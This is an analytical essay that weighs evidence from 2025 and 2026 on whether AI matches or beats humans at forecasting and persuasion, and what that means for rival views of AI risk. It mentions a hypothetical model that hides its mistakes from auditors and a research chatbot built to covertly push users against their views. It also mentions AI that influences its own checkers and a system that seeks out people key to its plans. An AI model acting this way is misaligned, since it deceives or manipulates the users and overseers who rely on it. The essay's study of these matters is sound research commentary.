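Someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely can also favour strong and expensive precautions if the possible harm is large enough. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. With about eight billion people alive, even the 1% chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths. But that was one sceptic's view of a hypothetical risk, and the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at well below 1%.

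Agreement on policy is worth pursuing even if it covers only modest measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that these will be very difficult to achieve, and that if opponents who agree on them can't get them adopted, there is little hope for anything more radical. Someone worried about AI might reply that modest measures could be adopted in place of the stronger ones she thinks necessary. Whether that happens depends on politics as much as on which worldview is right.

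The shared policies also leave some of the hardest decisions open. Both teams oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. The *AI 2027* team is more afraid of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to an AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain part of people's work.

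Audits could divide them sooner. The joint statement says independent auditors should examine AI systems during and after training, but not what they would have to find before a company must stop. Suppose an auditor finds that a very capable model sometimes hides its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor might be satisfied if the company restricted what the model could reach and monitored it closely. If the model were close to strong AGI, the *AI 2027* team might want the company to stop training it, because the team expects such restrictions to fail.

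## Predicted limits on AI that have since been tested

Participants in the July 2025 workshop found no near-term prediction that divided the two teams, but Narayanan and Kapoor had published a good candidate three months earlier. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

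Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about a good deal, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, he calls this prediction a great test case and admits he has found no decisive refutation of it. If AI forecasters reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI forecasters go far beyond that level, he thinks we should worry that AI will do so in other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, so their prediction could be proved wrong at any time, but confirming it requires a deadline like Alexander's.

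### Machines against superforecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, while its "market" questions are about events that people are already forecasting or betting on at sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

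The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The superforecasters' median forecast was still slightly ahead overall. But if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi's system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no model had done before.

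Failing to find a difference between AI and superforecasters doesn't show that they are equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the questions AI answered in 2026. That estimate becomes less reliable every month.

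Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained mainly in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally make and update forecasts together, and experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they had teams particularly in mind.

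Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Market questions are supposed to require judgement about unusual events, but the published examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These questions required some forecasting, because the sports and climate records that settle them were not yet available when the forecasts were due. But they mostly involved analysing a long series of figures, which machines do well. If many market questions are like these, Cassi's lead on them is little evidence of how well it forecasts elections and wars.

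Another worry is that the models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Nobody has established how far the newest models do the same. A model that repeats the market price is relying on human judgement, so it could match good forecasters without being able to forecast well itself.

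Good Judgment's best evidence that superforecasters can still do better than AI comes from forecasts of American interest rates. In a test by the Financial Times, an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's decisions about as well as the market did, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, market prices implied a little over 90%, and the AI's estimate was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0064, and someone who habitually rounded 92% up to 100% would look just as good until the first time she was wrong. Good Judgment also chose this example and has a commercial interest in the comparison, and it describes its own comparisons of people with language models as a small sample.

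### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by asking its professional forecasters to answer current questions alongside the bots. The table shows how the team of the best bots scored against the professionals, in points per question, where zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
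| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Forecasting bots were falling further behind professional forecasters when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, but a year later they had almost caught up. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's finding that its professionals led every quarterly contest by a large margin. That was a fair summary of 2024 and most of 2025, but the results from the two 2026 seasons do not support it.

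These ties are imprecise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time. This implies a standard error of about three points, so either the professionals or the bots could really be six points better. The comparison shows that the bots have improved greatly since early 2025, but not which side is ahead.

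The tie also holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In the previous season, though, professionals had taken nine of the top ten individual places, and in the summer they took six.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer contest. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's October 2026 article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

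One contest of about fifty questions is a poor measure of skill, since the winner always needs luck. Preseen's bot was third in the spring but fortieth partway through the summer. But de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, with a bot first and a person second, which is harder to attribute to one bot's luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. The evidence up to December 2026 is consistent with this, as AI now forecasts roughly as well as trained people do. This doesn't support their view much yet, because anyone who expected AI to overtake people also expected it to match them first.

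### Whether the machines will level off

Alexander's estimates suggest how large a meaningful lead would be. On his rough scale in Astral Codex Ten, GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster about 100. The best human team, working in good conditions, scores between 40 and 50, so a machine that scored just above the professionals would still be behind the best people. Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 in July 2026 and thought bots were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would reach 50 after 21 months, in the spring of 2028, close to his two-year deadline.

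Some new evidence supports the case for a plateau. Alexander asked an AI to repeat Daniel Reeves's 2010 analysis of sports forecasts with recent data from much larger markets, and it found almost no improvement. He couldn't follow its reasoning well enough to vouch for the result. If it is right, sports forecasts have become barely more accurate since 2010 despite enormous amounts of money and attention.

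Politics may leave more room for better forecasts. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics extremely well could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. If so, the question is hard more because we know too little than because events are random. But it will take decades to resolve, so forecasting contests will mostly use questions that resolve sooner and may be less predictable.

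de Neufville gives a reason to expect AI to go further, though he works with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer. He used to think machines would struggle because they lack the feel for how things usually turn out that people get from living among them. He now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

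This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasting is unlike chess. If de Neufville is right, speed helps in forecasting too, because it lets a machine replace guesses with research. They could reply that extra research soon stops improving forecasts, since most elections don't depend on a document that only a machine would have time to read.

A plateau in accuracy would be hard to interpret if the machines were still copying market prices. People set those prices, so the machines' accuracy would stay close to the human level even if the events were much more predictable. To test for irreducible error, the organisers would have to hide the prices, or at least check whether the machine or the market was right when they disagreed.

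The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment fears that this will only replace one outdated baseline with another. It would prefer a continuing public contest in which people and machines can update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. Such a contest would be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, especially if the people worked in teams. Both sides would still have to say in advance how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

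### Persuasion in the open

Compared with people, AI has done better at persuasion than at forecasting. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points AI moved it.

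| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them used a tool to review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

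The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true.

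Narayanan and Kapoor expected few real tasks to be like chess, where speed alone can win, but typed argument apparently is. They might point out that their prediction allowed people simple automated tools, while Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use a stock of prepared arguments. A debater who could insert a well-researched paragraph with one click might have closed much of the gap. These results also concern opinions about policy, whereas the prediction was about people acting against their own interest.

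### Whether giving to charity counts

The fourth experiment did measure an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

If giving money away counts as acting against one's interest, AI has clearly outperformed trained humans, and the prediction has failed. Giving is against one's interest in the narrow sense that it leaves the giver poorer. But someone who learns what a donation can do for a child, and gives because she cares about children, has acted on her own values. Narayanan and Kapoor also wouldn't accept 21 pence as a serious sacrifice, since they have objected to a similar experiment in which the bonus was £20.

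Their objection is fair, but the prediction as they worded it doesn't say what counts as a person's interest or how much that person has to lose. The dangers that worry people are closer to fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams and AI systems that influence the people who are supposed to check them, and donations to Save the Children are weak evidence about either.

Researchers could test the prediction about persuasion more directly without seriously harming anyone. They might offer people a choice between £20 and a lottery ticket worth £5 on average, and have AI systems and trained salespeople try to talk them into taking the ticket. Nobody could defend taking the ticket as support for a good cause. Narayanan and Kapoor might still find the stakes too low, but they could say beforehand what amount would satisfy them. Until someone runs such a test, the prediction is too loosely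 worded to score.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children gave about as much of a new £1 bonus as people who had talked to a canvasser. A short-lived effect can still do harm, for example if someone falls for a scam before it fades.

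### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned subject for 15 minutes, but in everyday use a chatbot needs an opportunity to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. With some people, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

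Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign shifted it by an estimated 1 point, and the true effect could easily be zero.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention. This rarity explains only part of the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the hidden message, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. A hidden mention was typically about 54 words long, in a conversation about something else. People also became slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing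 to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

This study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it involved no human persuaders and no actions against people's own interests. It supports their more general view that an ability shown in controlled conditions may have little effect where people use AI in practice. Someone who expects superintelligence will focus on the 21 points instead. A determined system could look for the few people who matter to its plans and talk to them openly, and an average over thousands of ordinary users is little evidence of how that would go.

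### Forecasts that came true too early

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

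When the organisers checked the forecasts that year, the experts had given this result an 8.6% chance of happening so soon, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had therefore rated it about 3.7 times as likely. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should, on this evidence alone, have become about 79% confident that the experts had it. The experts' forecast was better, but both groups had considered the result very unlikely.

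The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, and the organisers found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much long-run risk they saw. These results therefore don't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. A superforecaster whose Olympiad forecast was ten years out should expect powerful AI sooner than she did in 2022. Whether she should also expect it to kill everyone depends on why she doubted that. Her case is much weaker if she mainly thought there would be plenty of time to prepare, but the gold medal gives her little reason to change her mind if she thought people would notice a dangerous system and shut it down.

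AI has continued to improve quickly at mathematics. In June 2026, Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten research problems in the First Proof test. Five months later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities that maintain Lean confirmed the proof. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), he announced that the work also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. On the same day, mathematicians announced a separate proof of the generalised hypothesis, found without AI. If that proof holds up, human mathematicians had reached the result too, so the episode is better evidence of what the models can do than of what people can't.

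None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a theorem has no irreducible error, and a machine can keep trying to prove any statement that is provable. It casts more doubt on a forecast in both teams' joint statement of 2025, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast hasn't failed, because Alpöge guided the models for months. But the models have more than two years left to learn to work without him, which looks like a long time given the progress of the last five months.

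### Who has moved

People have changed their minds about particular AI abilities. In August 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thought they might be the wrong tool, since they didn't seem able to produce ideas near the edge of human knowledge. A year later he wrote that they were close to the best human forecasters, and that models that solve important open problems in mathematics had plainly overcome that limitation. His work for Preseen gives him a motive to be impressed, but he changed his view publicly after models did what he had doubted they could do.

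The *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later during 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI reached 2030, and earlier during 2026, when the team came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they can't be compared directly, but they show that the team responds to evidence about how fast AI is progressing. It has shown much less doubt that self-improving AI would transform the world soon after it arrives, and little has happened yet that could test that belief.

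Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed mainly in emphasis. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they chart views of AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously the person takes the obstacles that slow its effects. They put the heads of many AI companies among those who take only the transformation seriously, and themselves among those who take both seriously. Calling AI "transformative" fits their earlier description of it as normal, since they had compared it to electricity from the beginning.

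Their treatment of self-improvement has changed more. In the 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they said the AI community was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. Their new organisation exists partly to gather evidence on how likely it is. They still expect people and institutions to set the pace, but they have changed their view of what is worth measuring, and perhaps of how soon self-improvement could matter.

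Authors with a published thesis may be unusually slow to abandon it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began publishing results in 2025, surveys several hundred experts in successive waves, and most of them have no published thesis to defend. In the early waves, the median expert expected that by 2040 AI would have mattered about as much as electricity or the car did in the last century. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, although an expert can accept it and still expect the change to come much faster than they do.

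Alexander openly describes keeping his view despite unfavourable forecasts. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what each country's data centres were doing. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. In Astral Codex Ten, he admits that the numbers alarmed him but says he hasn't lost hope, because forecasters have proved themselves on ordinary short-range questions and this question is very different. He also points out that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters, as they did with the Olympiad.

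Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but he gave them after seeing the answer. He had just written that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and he noticed the irony: "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." If he had decided beforehand which questions he would trust the systems on, and whether this was one of them, a reader could tell whether he was judging the forecasters' competence or protecting a plan he cared about.
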